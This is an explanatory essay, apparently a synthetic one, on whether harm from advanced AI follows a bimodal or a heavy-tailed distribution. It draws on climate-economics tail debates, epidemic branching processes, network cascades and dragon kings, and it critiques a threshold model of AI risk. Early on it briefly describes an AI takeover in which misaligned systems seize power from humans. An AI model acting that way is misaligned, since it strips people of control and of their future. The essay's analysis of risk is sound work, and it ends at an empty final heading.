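# Bimodal or heavy-tailed: the distribution of harm from advanced AI

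## What do the two shapes mean, and what is the climate comparison?

Harm from advanced AI could range from a fraud that empties one bank account to the death of everyone alive. A distribution of harm gives each size of harm a probability. Most of the discussion is about two shapes. A bimodal distribution has one cluster of probability at little harm and another at near-total loss, with a gap of low probability between them. A heavy-tailed distribution has no such gap. Larger losses are rarer, but the probability falls so slowly with size that extreme losses still matter to the total.

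Climate economists mostly use the heavy-tailed picture. In their models, damage rises smoothly with warming, and the tail comes from a small chance of very high warming. In many arguments about advanced AI, by contrast, people either keep control of the systems and suffer modest harm, or lose control and lose nearly everything. The choice between the two pictures affects how much a given reduction in risk is worth and which losses an insurer could cover.

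Nobody can estimate the shape of the distribution from historical data, because the data include no total losses. If total loss means extinction, nobody would survive to record one. A distribution of harm from advanced AI is therefore someone's set of probabilities about a single future, and it depends on what that person knows.

### Scales, tails and caps

Describing the distribution of harm requires a scale for measuring it. The number of deaths is the easiest scale to understand, and forecasting studies often use it, usually defining a global catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Harm can also be measured in money, which suits economists and insurers and covers destroyed property and lost output. A third scale, lost future value, includes everything that humanity could have gone on to do. An existential catastrophe is a loss near the top of this third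 scale, either human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

The same event can rank low on one scale and high on another. In an AI takeover, for example, misaligned AI systems (systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) seize effectively all power from humans. If the systems leave most people alive, the takeover ranks low on the scale of deaths but close to the top on the scale of lost future value.

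Every scale also has a cap, the largest possible loss. For deaths, the cap is the number of people alive, about 8 billion, and for money it is everything the world owns and produces.

The exceedance probability, written S(x), is the probability that harm is at least x. In a heavy-tailed distribution S(x) falls roughly as a power of x:

$$S(x) \approx C\,x^{-\alpha}$$

The number α is the tail exponent. A loss ten times as large is ten times less likely when α is 1, but only 1.6 times less likely when α is 0.2. A smaller α means a heavier tail, and when α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite unless losses are capped. A distribution that follows the power law exactly above some minimum loss is called a Pareto distribution.

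Writers use "fat-tailed", "heavy-tailed" and "long-tailed" loosely. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of such distributions in environmental economics, keep "fat-tailed" for power laws and "heavy-tailed" for the slightly milder class that includes the lognormal. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, counts the lognormal as fat-tailed too. *Long-Tailed and Thin-Tailed Distributions*, an appendix to the textbook AI Safety Book, uses "long-tailed" instead. All three contrast these distributions with thin-tailed ones, such as the normal distribution, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls quickly. The difference is large even at moderate distances from the mean. Conte and Kelly calculate that an outcome more than three standard deviations above the mean has a probability of 0.13% under a normal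 distribution and 1.5% under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3.

As an invented example of the heavy-tailed shape, suppose some class of AI disaster kills at least 800 people, and the death toll follows a Pareto distribution with α = 0.2, capped at 8 billion.

| Deaths (heavy-tailed example) | Probability of landing in this band | S(x) at the band's lower edge |
|---|---|---|
| 800 to 8,000 | 36.9% | 100% |
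| 8,000 to 80,000 | 23.3% | 63.1% |
| 80,000 to 800,000 | 14.7% | 39.8% |
| 800,000 to 8 million | 9.3% | 25.1% |
| 8 million to 80 million | 5.8% | 15.8% |
| 80 million to 800 million | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| 800 million to just under 8 billion | 2.3% | 6.3% |
| Everyone (8 billion) | 4.0% | 4.0% |

A bimodal distribution with the same chance of killing everyone could look like this:

| Deaths (bimodal example) | Probability of landing in this band | S(x) at the band's lower edge |
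|---|---|---|
| 800 to 8,000 | 80.0% | 100% |
| 8,000 to 80,000 | 14.0% | 20.0% |
| 80,000 to 800,000 | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| 800,000 to 8 million | 0.2% | 5.0% |
| 8 million to 80 million | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| 80 million to 800 million | 0.1% | 4.7% |
| 800 million to just under 8 billion | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| Everyone (8 billion) | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The chance of extinction is 4.0% in both examples, but they differ in the probability of smaller losses. The probability of losing at least 80,000 people, but not everyone, is 35.8% in the heavy-tailed example and 2.0% in the bimodal one. The exceedance column shows the same difference. Between 800,000 and 800 million deaths, it falls by a factor of four in the first table and hardly changes in the second, where the flat stretch of S(x) indicates a gap between clusters.

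The gap also changes how likely a partial disaster is to end up killing everyone. Once deaths reach 80,000, the chance that everyone dies is 10% in the heavy-tailed example (4.0 out of 39.8) and 67% in the bimodal one (4.0 out of 6.0).

### The label depends on the axis and the cap

In the heavy-tailed table, probability declines steadily down the column until the last row, extinction, where it rises from 2.3% to 4.0%. The process producing the deaths doesn't change there. The Pareto distribution extends to 80 billion deaths and beyond, but only 8 billion people exist, so all the probability past that cap is counted as extinction and forms a second cluster.

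How much the pile stands out depends on α. The pile holds 1/(10^α − 1) times as much probability as the tenfold band just beneath it. When α is below about 0.3, the pile is larger than the band. When α is 1, it is only a ninth as large, and few people would call the distribution bimodal. But the pile exists for any α, so the same distribution can be both heavy-tailed and bimodal.

The choice of axis affects the apparent shape just as much. The table uses bands that each cover a tenfold range. The same Pareto distribution looks clearly bimodal on an axis that shows the fraction of humanity killed in equal steps, because 93.7% of the probability lies below a tenth of humanity, 2.3% lies between a tenth and all of humanity, and 4.0% lies at all of humanity.

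Measuring harm on a different scale, unlike redrawing the same data, can change the tail itself. If harm on one scale is the square of harm on another, the squared scale has half the exponent and a heavier tail. If one scale is the logarithm of the other, a power law becomes an exponential, which is thin-tailed. The tail for hurricanes also depends on the scale. Conte and Kelly point out that the most intense hurricane on record by central pressure beat the previous record by about 1%, which is typical of thin-tailed quantities. Measured by damage in money, Katrina leads the next most costly storm by 10%, and that storm leads the third by 44%. Conte and Kelly's estimates reject a thin tail for damage.

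Of the possible scales for harm from AI, lost future value is the most likely to produce a gap in the distribution. Suppose a war kills half of humanity and civilisation then recovers over a few centuries. Measured in deaths, the harm is halfway to the cap. Measured in lost future value, it may be close to zero if the future is long. Two people who agree about every event can therefore describe the distribution differently, one calling it bimodal because they measure future value and the other calling it heavy-tailed because they measure deaths. People who disagree about the shape should first check that they are using the same scale.

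### Clusters of outcomes, camps of experts, doubt about a probability

Disagreement about AI risk is easy to mistake for a bimodal distribution of harm. Suppose half of a panel puts the chance of extinction at 1% and the other half at 40%. A histogram of their answers has two humps because the panellists disagree. It doesn't show whether they expect disasters of intermediate size, and every one of them might believe in a smooth heavy tail. A panel could also agree unanimously on a bimodal distribution, such as a 5% chance of extinction, a 95% chance of trivial harm and nothing in between.

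A forecaster who cannot decide whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 10%, and gives each equal weight, should treat it as 6% for any single decision. This doubt affects how fast the forecaster should learn from new evidence, but it doesn't add possible outcomes or create a gap between them.

Uncertainty about how spread out the outcomes are changes the shape of a forecaster's distribution. Suppose harm follows a normal distribution around zero, and the forecaster gives equal weight to a standard deviation of 1 and one of 3. The chance of an outcome above 6 is then about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the wider candidate. Using the average standard deviation of 2 would give only 0.13%. Both candidates are thin-tailed, but mixing them puts far more probability in the extremes than averaging their standard deviations does. If the candidates instead had centres far apart, the mixture would have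 two clusters. So a forecaster's distribution can be heavy-tailed or bimodal because the world is, or because the forecaster is unsure which thin-tailed world this is. The best-known argument about climate catastrophe relies on the forecaster's uncertainty producing a heavy tail in this way.

### How climate economics gets a smooth heavy tail

The climate calculation has two inputs. The first is the equilibrium climate sensitivity, the long-run rise in average surface temperature from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3°C and a 66% probability that the true value lies between 2.5°C and 4.0°C, as cited in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy.

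The uncertainty is lopsided for a reason that takes one line of algebra. Without feedbacks, a doubling would warm the planet by 1.2°C. Warming then melts ice, adds water vapour and changes clouds, which causes further warming. If these feedbacks return a fraction g of the warming, the total is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1.2}{1-g}$$

When the feedback g is 0.6, warming is 3°C. Warming falls to 2°C if g is 0.2 lower, but rises to 6°C if g is 0.2 higher. Equal errors in g therefore produce very unequal errors in warming, and thin-tailed uncertainty about g becomes heavy-tailed uncertainty about warming.

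The heaviness of the tail is less settled. If g has appreciable probability density near 1, the formula implies that the chance of exceeding a given warming falls as one over the warming, so α is 1. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) gives the same form. Conte and Kelly give an α of 2 for the same feedback model. This would make the tail thinner, with the chance falling as one over the warming squared, which does not follow from the formula above.

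Weitzman read 22 published studies as giving roughly a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 7°C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C. He then added the greenhouse gases that warming would release from permafrost and soils. These raise g by only about 0.067, but when g is close to 1, a small increase raises sensitivity a lot, so 7°C becomes 11.5°C and 10°C becomes 22.6°C. He rounded to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called the figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

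They now look too high. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, estimated a 66% range of 2.6°C to 3.9°C, and evidence from past climates was the strongest argument against anything above 4.5°C. According to *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse*, that kind of evidence led to the first substantial narrowing of the range in decades. *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (2026) gives a newer estimate of 2.17°C to 3.83°C. But narrowing the middle of the distribution does not establish how the far tail declines. As of 2021, Conte and Kelly knew of no study that had tested whether the estimated distributions fall off polynomially or exponentially.

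The second input is the damage function, which converts a temperature into a share of output lost. The standard one belongs to DICE, the most widely used model of this type, which the economist William Nordhaus developed. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) presents the latest version, in which the share lost is a quadratic function of warming that reaches 3.1% of output at 3°C and 7.0% at 4.5°C. Of the 3.1%, 1.6 points come from published damage studies, 1.0 from tipping points, and 0.5 from an allowance for missing impacts, which is based on judgement. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that the function is not well suited to warming above 4°C.

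The tail is entirely above 4°C. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the damage function as the most contested object in this literature, and the dispute is mostly about how steeply damage rises with temperature. Weitzman proposed adding a high power of temperature, so that half of output is lost at 6°C, compared with about 12% under the DICE quadratic. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026) notes that Nordhaus has kept the quadratic form since 1992. It averages nine alternative functions, weighted by how well each fits the available estimates, and assumes that richer countries suffer less from the same warming.

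Warming determines damage in this model, so the probability that damage exceeds some level is the probability that warming exceeds the temperature that causes it. If the chance of exceeding a temperature falls as a power law with exponent a, and damage grows as temperature to the power γ, then the exponent for damage is a/γ. With Millner's values of 1 for a and 2 for γ, the exponent is 0.5. With the γ of 6.7 that he takes from Weitzman's later work, it is 0.15. Both are smaller than a, so damage has a heavier tail than warming even though it rises smoothly with temperature.

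As in the table of deaths, the cap piles up probability at the maximum. The exponent of 0.15 is well below 0.3, so if the power laws held all the way up, total loss would be more than twice as likely as a partial loss of 10% or more. Even a smooth climate model would therefore look bimodal if its damage function were steep enough.

### Weitzman's theorem and Nordhaus's reply

Weitzman asked how such a tail affects a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose C is future consumption after climate damage, with today's consumption set at 1. People value an extra unit of consumption more when they have less, and economists commonly write that value as C to the power −η, where η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth a hundred times as much to a society living on a tenth of today's consumption as it is to us today. If M is the value of an extra future unit in terms of consumption now,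 its expected value, E[M], is the amount society should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit later.

If C can fall all the way to zero, M can be infinite, so Weitzman put a floor under C. The floor depends on a number λ, which stands for how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own end. He modelled it on the value that economists put on a statistical human life. A λ of 100 puts the floor at 1% of today's consumption and a λ of 1,000 puts it at 0.1%. His result, the Dismal Theorem, is

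$$\lim_{\lambda \to \infty} E[M \mid \lambda] = +\infty$$

As the worst outcome allowed in the analysis gets worse, the amount society should pay for a little security grows without limit, however much evidence it has already collected.

The mechanism is the doubt about spread described earlier. Weitzman assumed that people don't know the true spread of the logarithm of consumption and must estimate it from a finite number of observations. Even if the true distribution is normal, averaging over the possible spreads gives a Student's t distribution, which has a power-law tail. Further down that tail, probability shrinks as a power while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially, so the value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks. More observations make the power steeper but never make the decline exponential.

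E[M] is finite for any fixed floor, and Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He objected that removing it with a floor, a truncation or some other device gives a large number that depends on the device. The result of the cost-benefit analysis then depends on a cap that nobody knows how to set.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepted the mathematics but disputed how widely it applies. He distinguished two ways a tail can matter, using the example of a building code for earthquakes. Suppose planners who consider only the once-a-century earthquake forbid building within 100 metres of a fault. Under weak tail dominance, considering rarer earthquakes increases that distance substantially, but only up to a limit. Under strong tail dominance, the distance grows without limit, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, as the planners consider ever rarer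 earthquakes. The theorem describes strong tail dominance, which Nordhaus argued requires both that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without bound as consumption approaches zero and that the tail is very heavy, more so than "heavy-tailed" alone implies.

Nordhaus found the first condition implausible because it commits a society to spending $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid, however tiny the chance that it hits. For the second, he worked out that if the reciprocal of consumption has a Pareto tail with exponent k, strong tail dominance requires risk aversion above 1 + k. He then estimated k from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 across all the disasters in the sample, and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%, with a wide margin of error. If k is 3, risk aversion would have to exceed 4, which is higher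 than economists normally observe. He also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that climate sensitivity cannot exceed about 12°C, which cuts off the tail. He concluded that "no loaded gun" of strong tail dominance had turned up so far, but listed other candidates worth watching, including asteroids and "robotic enslavement". In the abstract of the published version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011), he is more guarded and finds no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

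Millner's calculation has the same structure as Nordhaus's but gives the opposite result. He derives the tail from the climate chain, which gives an exponent of 0.5 with a quadratic damage function and 0.15 with the steeper one. Expected welfare is then finite only if risk aversion is below 1.5 or 1.15, respectively, and Weitzman considered 2 a plausible value. Both economists are in effect comparing risk aversion with one plus a tail exponent, but Nordhaus takes the exponent from past national collapses, while Millner takes it from temperatures that have not occurred. The collapses are an obviously weak guide because they befell single countries while the rest of the world went on trading and sending aid. The climate chain is also weak because it extends a damage function far beyond the available data. The ice-core limit is a better objection to the infinite result than the collapses are,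 but a limit of 12°C still allows warming at which the damage function is guesswork.

The two sides also start from different distributions. Weitzman's power law is in the *logarithm* of consumption, which makes it heavier-tailed than any power law in consumption itself, so he begins with a far more extreme tail than the one Nordhaus tests. Weitzman's tail comes from doubt about the distribution's spread. In *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, the philosopher Dethier argues that the real disagreement is over whether to include such doubt, and that no further data will settle it. Weitzman and Nordhaus both thought catastrophe unlikely and its probability unknown, but Weitzman widened the distribution to reflect that uncertainty, while Nordhaus preferred to work with the best estimate and revise it later. The shape of a harm distribution depends partly on that choice, so two people with identical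 evidence about AI could arrive at different shapes.

### Is climate damage really smooth?

The comparison with AI assumes that climate damage has no gap in it, but some of that smoothness is a modelling convenience. Barrage and Nordhaus say that their quadratic damage function does not reflect concerns about threshold damages. They add a loss of 1% of output at 3°C for tipping points and scale that smoothly too. In *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a model of climate policy and asset prices, damages rise sharply past a threshold temperature, but along a smooth curve with no separate tipped state.

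Other models do put in a jump. In the one that Cai reviews at most length, the usual output after damage is multiplied by 1 − J. Before tipping, J is zero. In each period there is a chance of tipping into an irreversible state, and that chance is nil below a threshold temperature and rises with every fraction of a degree above it:

$$p_{\text{tip}} = 1 - \exp\{-h\,\max(0,\; T - T_{\text{threshold}})\}$$

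Here h sets how fast the hazard grows. Once tipping begins, J climbs through several stages of random length to an uncertain final level.

At a given temperature this model has two clusters, the worlds that have tipped and the worlds that have not. They are visible in the overall distribution only if the jump J is large enough. A jump of half of output would be visible, but a jump of a few percent is hidden by the uncertainty about everything else, and the random delays and random final damage blur it further.

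Results from tipping models vary widely and are mostly expressed as a change in the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In work that Cai co-authored, five interacting tipping risks, including the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and dieback of the Amazon rainforest, raise the initial cost nearly eightfold. In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) found a much smaller increase. They collected 52 papers, discarded those with no geophysical basis, and rebuilt the tipping points from the rest in a single model. All eight tipping points together raised the expected cost from $52 to $65 a tonne, or 24.5%. Allowing for every uncertainty they considered, the increase was 42.8%, and in about a tenth of runs the cost at least doubled.

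The social cost of carbon is the price of the damage from one more tonne of emissions, so it gives little direct information about the shape of the distribution of harm. Dietz and colleagues also estimate that tipping points reduce world consumption by about a further 1% at 3°C of warming and about 1.4% at 6°C, with reductions of more than 4% in some runs. Tipping points also widen the spread of possible consumption relative to the mean, by 79% in 2050 and 34% in 2100. The increases in the social cost of carbon are skewed, with a median of 18.8% and a 99.5th percentile of 132%. These effects lengthen the bad tail of a distribution that still has a single peak.

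Part of the reason is physical. Permafrost thaws gradually, and the models of it have no tipping point. The West Antarctic ice sheet does have one in these models, but sea level rises slowly after the ice sheet passes it, so even this abrupt change produces a fairly smooth loss.

The mildness could also reflect what the underlying papers left out. The module for Amazon dieback counts only the carbon that the forest would release, not the other costs of losing it. Critics led by Keen argued that the damages must be larger, and Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) agreed in *Reply to Keen et al* that their estimates were probably too low and rested on highly uncertain evidence. The finding of a single hump therefore depends on the assumption that no tipping point costs a large share of output by itself.

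The physics of climate does not rule out separate clusters either. *Alternative climatic steady states near the Permian–Triassic Boundary* models the Earth around the time of its largest mass extinction and finds three distinct steady climates, hot, warm and cold. Within each, temperature responds smoothly to carbon dioxide. If nobody knows which state such a planet will reach, its temperature has a multimodal distribution. For the distribution of harm to be bimodal, the hot state would have to destroy nearly everything of value and the others very little. Whether they would depends on the damage function above 4°C, where economists have almost no data.

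## What processes produce each shape?

A chain reaction, in which each failure may cause more failures, can produce either a heavy tail or a gap. The average number of further failures each one causes determines which shape appears. The largest disasters in a heavy tail therefore need no special cause, and a gap can appear without an abrupt physical change like the collapse of an ice sheet.

### One chain reaction, three distributions

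An epidemic is the simplest case. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average, independently of everyone else. Mathematicians call this a branching process, and the same model describes neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction. Corral and Font-Clos (2012), in *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*, apply it to earthquakes, in which one slipping patch of a fault can set off others.

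If R is 0.8, the first case leads on average to 0.8 cases in the next generation, 0.64 in the one after that, and so on. The average outbreak, counting the first case, is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R} = 5$$

Larger outbreaks happen, but beyond a few dozen cases their probability falls exponentially, so the tail is thin.

If R is exactly 1, each generation is on average as large as the one before. Every outbreak still dies out, because chance eventually produces a generation with no cases, but some grow very large first. The probability of at least n cases is about 0.8/√n, a power law with an α of 0.5. The 0.8 depends on how transmission varies between people, but *Outbreak size distributions in epidemics with multiple stages* (2012) shows that the exponent is the same for every branching process with a single type of case.

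If R is 1.5, an outbreak either dies out early or grows until it runs short of people to infect. Britton (2009), in *Stochastic epidemic models*, gives an equation for each outcome. Let q be the probability that an outbreak starting from one case dies out. For that to happen, every chain of infection that the first case starts must die out too. If the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent chance events, then

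$$q = e^{-R(1-q)}$$

and q is 0.42. In a large outbreak, let z be the fraction of the population that eventually catches the disease. A person escapes only by avoiding infection from everyone in that fraction, which gives

$$1 - z = e^{-Rz}$$

and z is 0.58. So about 42% of outbreaks die out, and the other 58% reach about 58% of the population. The two figures of 58% match because the second equation is the first with 1 − z in place of q.

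The next table gives the exceedance probabilities for all three values of R, assuming Poisson transmission and a population so large that 10,000 cases make little difference to it.

| R | At least 10 cases | At least 100 | At least 1,000 | At least 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12% | 0.14% | under 1 in a trillion | effectively zero |
| 1 | 26% | 8.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 58% | 58% | 58% |

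In the bottom row, the flat stretch that indicates a gap continues until outbreaks cover more than half the population. Britton also simulated 10,000 epidemics with R at 1.5 in a community of 1,000. He let the length of infection vary from person to person, which makes early extinction more likely, and 68% of the outbreaks stayed small. Nearly all the others infected between about 480 and 680 people.

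The mechanism is the same in every row. Raising R from 0.8 to 1.5 turns a thin-tailed distribution into a heavy-tailed one and then into a bimodal one.

The heavy tail at R = 1 also ends well short of the whole population. As an outbreak grows, it uses up the people it could infect, which pushes R below 1. *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold* finds that the largest outbreaks at the threshold grow only as the population to the power 2/3. For 8 billion people, that is roughly 4 million, or 0.05% of humanity. A chain reaction at R = 1 would therefore not pile up probability at extinction, unlike the Pareto example given earlier, where nothing slowed the process on the way there.

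### Why would R be close to 1?

This mechanism produces a power law only if R is almost exactly 1, a requirement that Corral and Font-Clos emphasise. Earthquakes nevertheless follow a power law over a huge range of energies, with an α of about 0.67. The usual explanation is self-organised criticality, in which feedback pushes the system to the threshold and keeps it there. Something similar could happen with a technology if people relaxed their precautions while failures stayed small and tightened them after each large one.

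A less demanding explanation is that R varies between kinds of incident, so no single incident has to be exactly at the threshold. The average outbreak has 1/(1 − R) cases, so if R ranges up to 1, the average size has a power-law tail with an α of 1. Uncertain feedbacks produce the same kind of tail for climate sensitivity.

Uncertainty about R above the threshold changes the shape less. As R rises from 1.1 to 1.5, the fraction of the population infected in a large outbreak rises from 18% to 58%. A forecaster who knows only that R is in that range should expect a broad upper cluster, but a wide gap would still separate it from outbreaks of a few dozen cases.

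Containment can fill the gap between small and large outcomes. Rapallo, Scalas and Terna (2025), in *How many outbreaks before an epidemic?*, simulated COVID-19 in the Italian region of Piedmont, scaled down to 4,350 people. Without restrictions, the 5,000 runs split clearly into outbreaks that fizzled out and epidemics that typically infected about 56% of the population. When they added the school closures and lockdown of early 2020, epidemics of every size appeared, up to a maximum of about 41%, and the two clusters became hard to tell apart. The disease was the same in both sets of runs, but the restrictions lowered R partway through, which produced the mid-sized epidemics. The shape therefore depends on how fast people respond compared with how fast the harm spreads.

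### Watts's cascades

A single contact can be enough to pass on a disease, but many failures need several to spread. A bank, for example, may survive the default of one large borrower but not of three. Watts (2002) modelled this kind of spread with a threshold rule in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*. Every node in a random network starts off, and switches on permanently once at least a fraction φ of its neighbours are on. Watts switched on one node at random and counted how many others followed.

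In Watts's main example, φ is 0.18. A node with five neighbours switches on as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%. A node with six neighbours needs two, because one in six is 17%. Watts calls the nodes that a single neighbour can switch on "vulnerable" and the others "stable". A cascade starting from one node can become global only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that runs through the whole network.

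A network with too few connections is in pieces, so it has no such cluster. Too many connections also prevent one, because most nodes then have so many neighbours that a single neighbour makes no difference. Global cascades are possible between these limits, which in this example are averages of roughly one and six neighbours per node. The two limits produce different distributions.

Near the sparse limit, where nodes have an average of 1.05 neighbours, almost every node is vulnerable, and a cascade stops only where the connections run out. The sizes of the connected pieces follow a power law, so cascade sizes do too. Their α is 0.5, the same as for an epidemic at R = 1, because following the links of a sparse random network is also a branching process at its threshold.

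Near the dense limit, with an average of 6.14 neighbours, more than half the nodes are stable, and nearly every cascade stops after a few steps. But a sparse cluster of vulnerable nodes still runs through the network. If a cascade reaches that cluster, the whole cluster switches on. Many stable nodes then have several neighbours switched on, so they switch too, and the cascade spreads through the whole connected network. In 1,000 trials on a network of 1,000 nodes, Watts saw this happen once. All the other cascades were tiny, so the distribution is bimodal.

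Watts thought the dense case was harder to anticipate. In the sparse case, medium-sized cascades give some warning, and an observer can use them to estimate the tail. A network near the dense limit "will in general be indistinguishable from one that is highly stable" until it fails. If the chance of a global cascade is 1 in 1,000 per shock, an observer has a 37% chance of seeing none in 1,000 shocks. An epidemic with R at 1.5 is also bimodal but much easier to recognise. The chance that ten outbreaks in a row die out is only about 1 in 6,000. A bimodal distribution is therefore especially hard to detect when the upper cluster has little probability.

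Near the dense limit, extra connections make global cascades rarer but larger, until the cascades stop occurring. This pattern is only a general guide to when a network is safe. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports global cascades in simulated networks well inside the region where Watts's theory for infinite networks rules them out. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, find that in highly connected networks, further connections can help or hinder a cascade, depending on how many nodes have low thresholds.

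Watts did not claim to know which distribution real systems follow. He noted that too few data on cascade sizes existed to tell.

### Dragon kings

The global cascade in the dense network is far larger than the small cascades would suggest. The physicist Didier Sornette named such events dragon kings in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009). A dragon king is an extreme event that doesn't follow the power law fitted to smaller events, because it was produced by an amplifying mechanism that is mostly inactive in them. A distribution with dragon kings has a heavy-tailed body and an extra hump among the largest events.

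*Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) describes the best-documented case, an epilepsy experiment by Osorio and colleagues. Nine rats received low doses of a drug that causes convulsions, and the energies of their seizures followed a power law. Another 19 rats received the highest dose they could tolerate. Their seizures also followed a power law, but with an added group of very large seizures of a characteristic size.

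The experimenters proposed that a higher dose strengthens the coupling between neurons. *Are Epileptic Seizures Quakes of the Brain?* (2011) summarises the general pattern they proposed for such systems. When the parts are weakly coupled and very different, they act independently. Stronger coupling or greater similarity produces a power law, and still more of either makes the parts fire together in system-wide events. The experiment used few rats, but changing the dose changed the shape of the distribution, which is better evidence than a single outlier would be.

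No experiment supports most other proposed dragon kings. The original example was financial drawdowns, which are falls in price from a peak to the next low. According to *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024), extreme drawdowns are 10 to 100 times more frequent than the distribution of ordinary ones predicts. But a poorly chosen distribution for the ordinary drawdowns would give the same result.

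Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, tested this. They fitted a stretched exponential, the type of curve that Sornette's group had used, to all 1,543 drawdowns of the NASDAQ index between 1971 and 2000, and nearly all of the largest tenth were outliers. When they fitted the curve only to the upper tail, leaving out the top 1%, even the most extreme drawdowns were consistent with it. Similarly, among American catastrophe losses between 1990 and 2004, Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake look like outliers from a Pareto distribution fitted to every loss, but not from a power law fitted to the tail. Janczura and Weron concluded that whether an event is a dragon king depends on the model.

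Sornette and Ouillon replied that needing one curve for small drawdowns and another for large ones is itself evidence of two mechanisms. But the two curves show only that a single stretched exponential doesn't fit the whole range, and a heavier-tailed distribution could still fit all of it. Independent evidence of the second mechanism, as in the rat experiment, would strengthen their reply.

An isolated giant event is also weaker evidence of bimodality than it looks. In a sample from a Pareto distribution, the probability that the largest event is at least ten times the second largest is 10^−α, whatever the sample size, which is 10% when α is 1 and 32% when α is 0.5. A heavy tail alone can therefore produce an event as dominant as the Fukushima disaster, which caused nearly 60% of the total damage from 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, according to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley,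 Sovacool and Sornette, 2015).

Assuming a second cluster without good evidence can also be dangerous. Some seismologists held that each fault segment has a characteristic largest earthquake, which is the same idea as a dragon king. Sornette and Ouillon point out that official hazard calculations for the Tohoku region of Japan relied on this hypothesis and treated a magnitude 9 earthquake as essentially impossible before one struck there in March 2011.

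### Perrier's threshold model

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive heavy-tailed losses from AI without a chain reaction. In the model, a control parameter c varies at random. Perrier suggests that c might stand for training compute, how agentic a system is, or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards. Below a critical value c\*, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above c\*, it moves to a new state x, and the loss Y is a power of x.

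The paper's theorem is that, for large losses y,

$$P(Y > y) = P\big(c \ge c^* + \eta(y)\big)$$

where the offset η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. The probability of a huge loss would then be practically the same as the probability of crossing the threshold. Perrier also concludes that the losses have a Pareto-like tail.

The proof uses two incompatible descriptions of how x behaves just above the threshold. It first assumes that x diverges to infinity as c approaches c\* from above. It then allows x to be either a negative or a positive power of the distance from the threshold, but the remaining steps use the positive power, so x starts at zero and grows as c moves away from c\*. The two cases have to be tested separately. Below, d is the distance c − c\* and k is a positive exponent.

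If the loss diverges at the threshold, then Y = d^−k, and Y exceeds y only when d is smaller than y^(−1/k). As long as c has a positive probability density f at the threshold, the probability of this is about

$$P(Y > y) \approx f\,y^{-1/k}$$

This is a Pareto tail with an α of 1/k, and it comes only from values of c close to the threshold. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a general review, lists this as a standard way to generate a power law. But even this version does not support the theorem. The largest losses occur when c is within a small distance of the threshold, not beyond it, so their probability falls to zero as y grows, while the probability of crossing the threshold stays the same.

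If the loss grows with distance from the threshold, then Y = d^k, and Y exceeds y only when d is greater than y^(1/k). The required d now increases with y, which contradicts the theorem. The loss is small near the threshold and large only when c goes far past it. If k = 1 and c is normally distributed, the loss has a thin tail. If c has a Pareto tail with exponent a, the loss has a Pareto tail with exponent a/k, but that heavy tail comes from the one assumed for c.

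Perrier's worked example is of the growing kind. It is a fold, a standard form from the mathematics of sudden transitions, in which x grows as the square root of d. If the loss is proportional to x, k is 0.5 and the loss has a lighter tail than c. The example has no stable state below the threshold, so it does not describe a safe system that tips.

Perrier's introduction suggests a different process, a sudden jump to a distant state. If x jumps straight to a large finite value once c passes c\*, the loss is either zero or large, so its distribution is bimodal.

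| Loss just above the threshold | What produces the largest losses | Shape of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, and smaller further away | c barely past the threshold | Pareto tail, α = 1/k |
| Near zero, and larger further away | c far past the threshold | Depends on the tail of c |
| Large and roughly fixed | Any crossing | Bimodal |

Only the first row gives what Perrier set out to derive, and it is hard to believe for the parameters the paper suggests. If c were training compute, a system that barely crossed the threshold would do more damage than one with a hundred times as much compute. Divergence is more plausible on the safe side of the threshold, as in 1/(1 − R), where amplification grows without limit as R approaches 1 from below.

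### What one would have to know about AI

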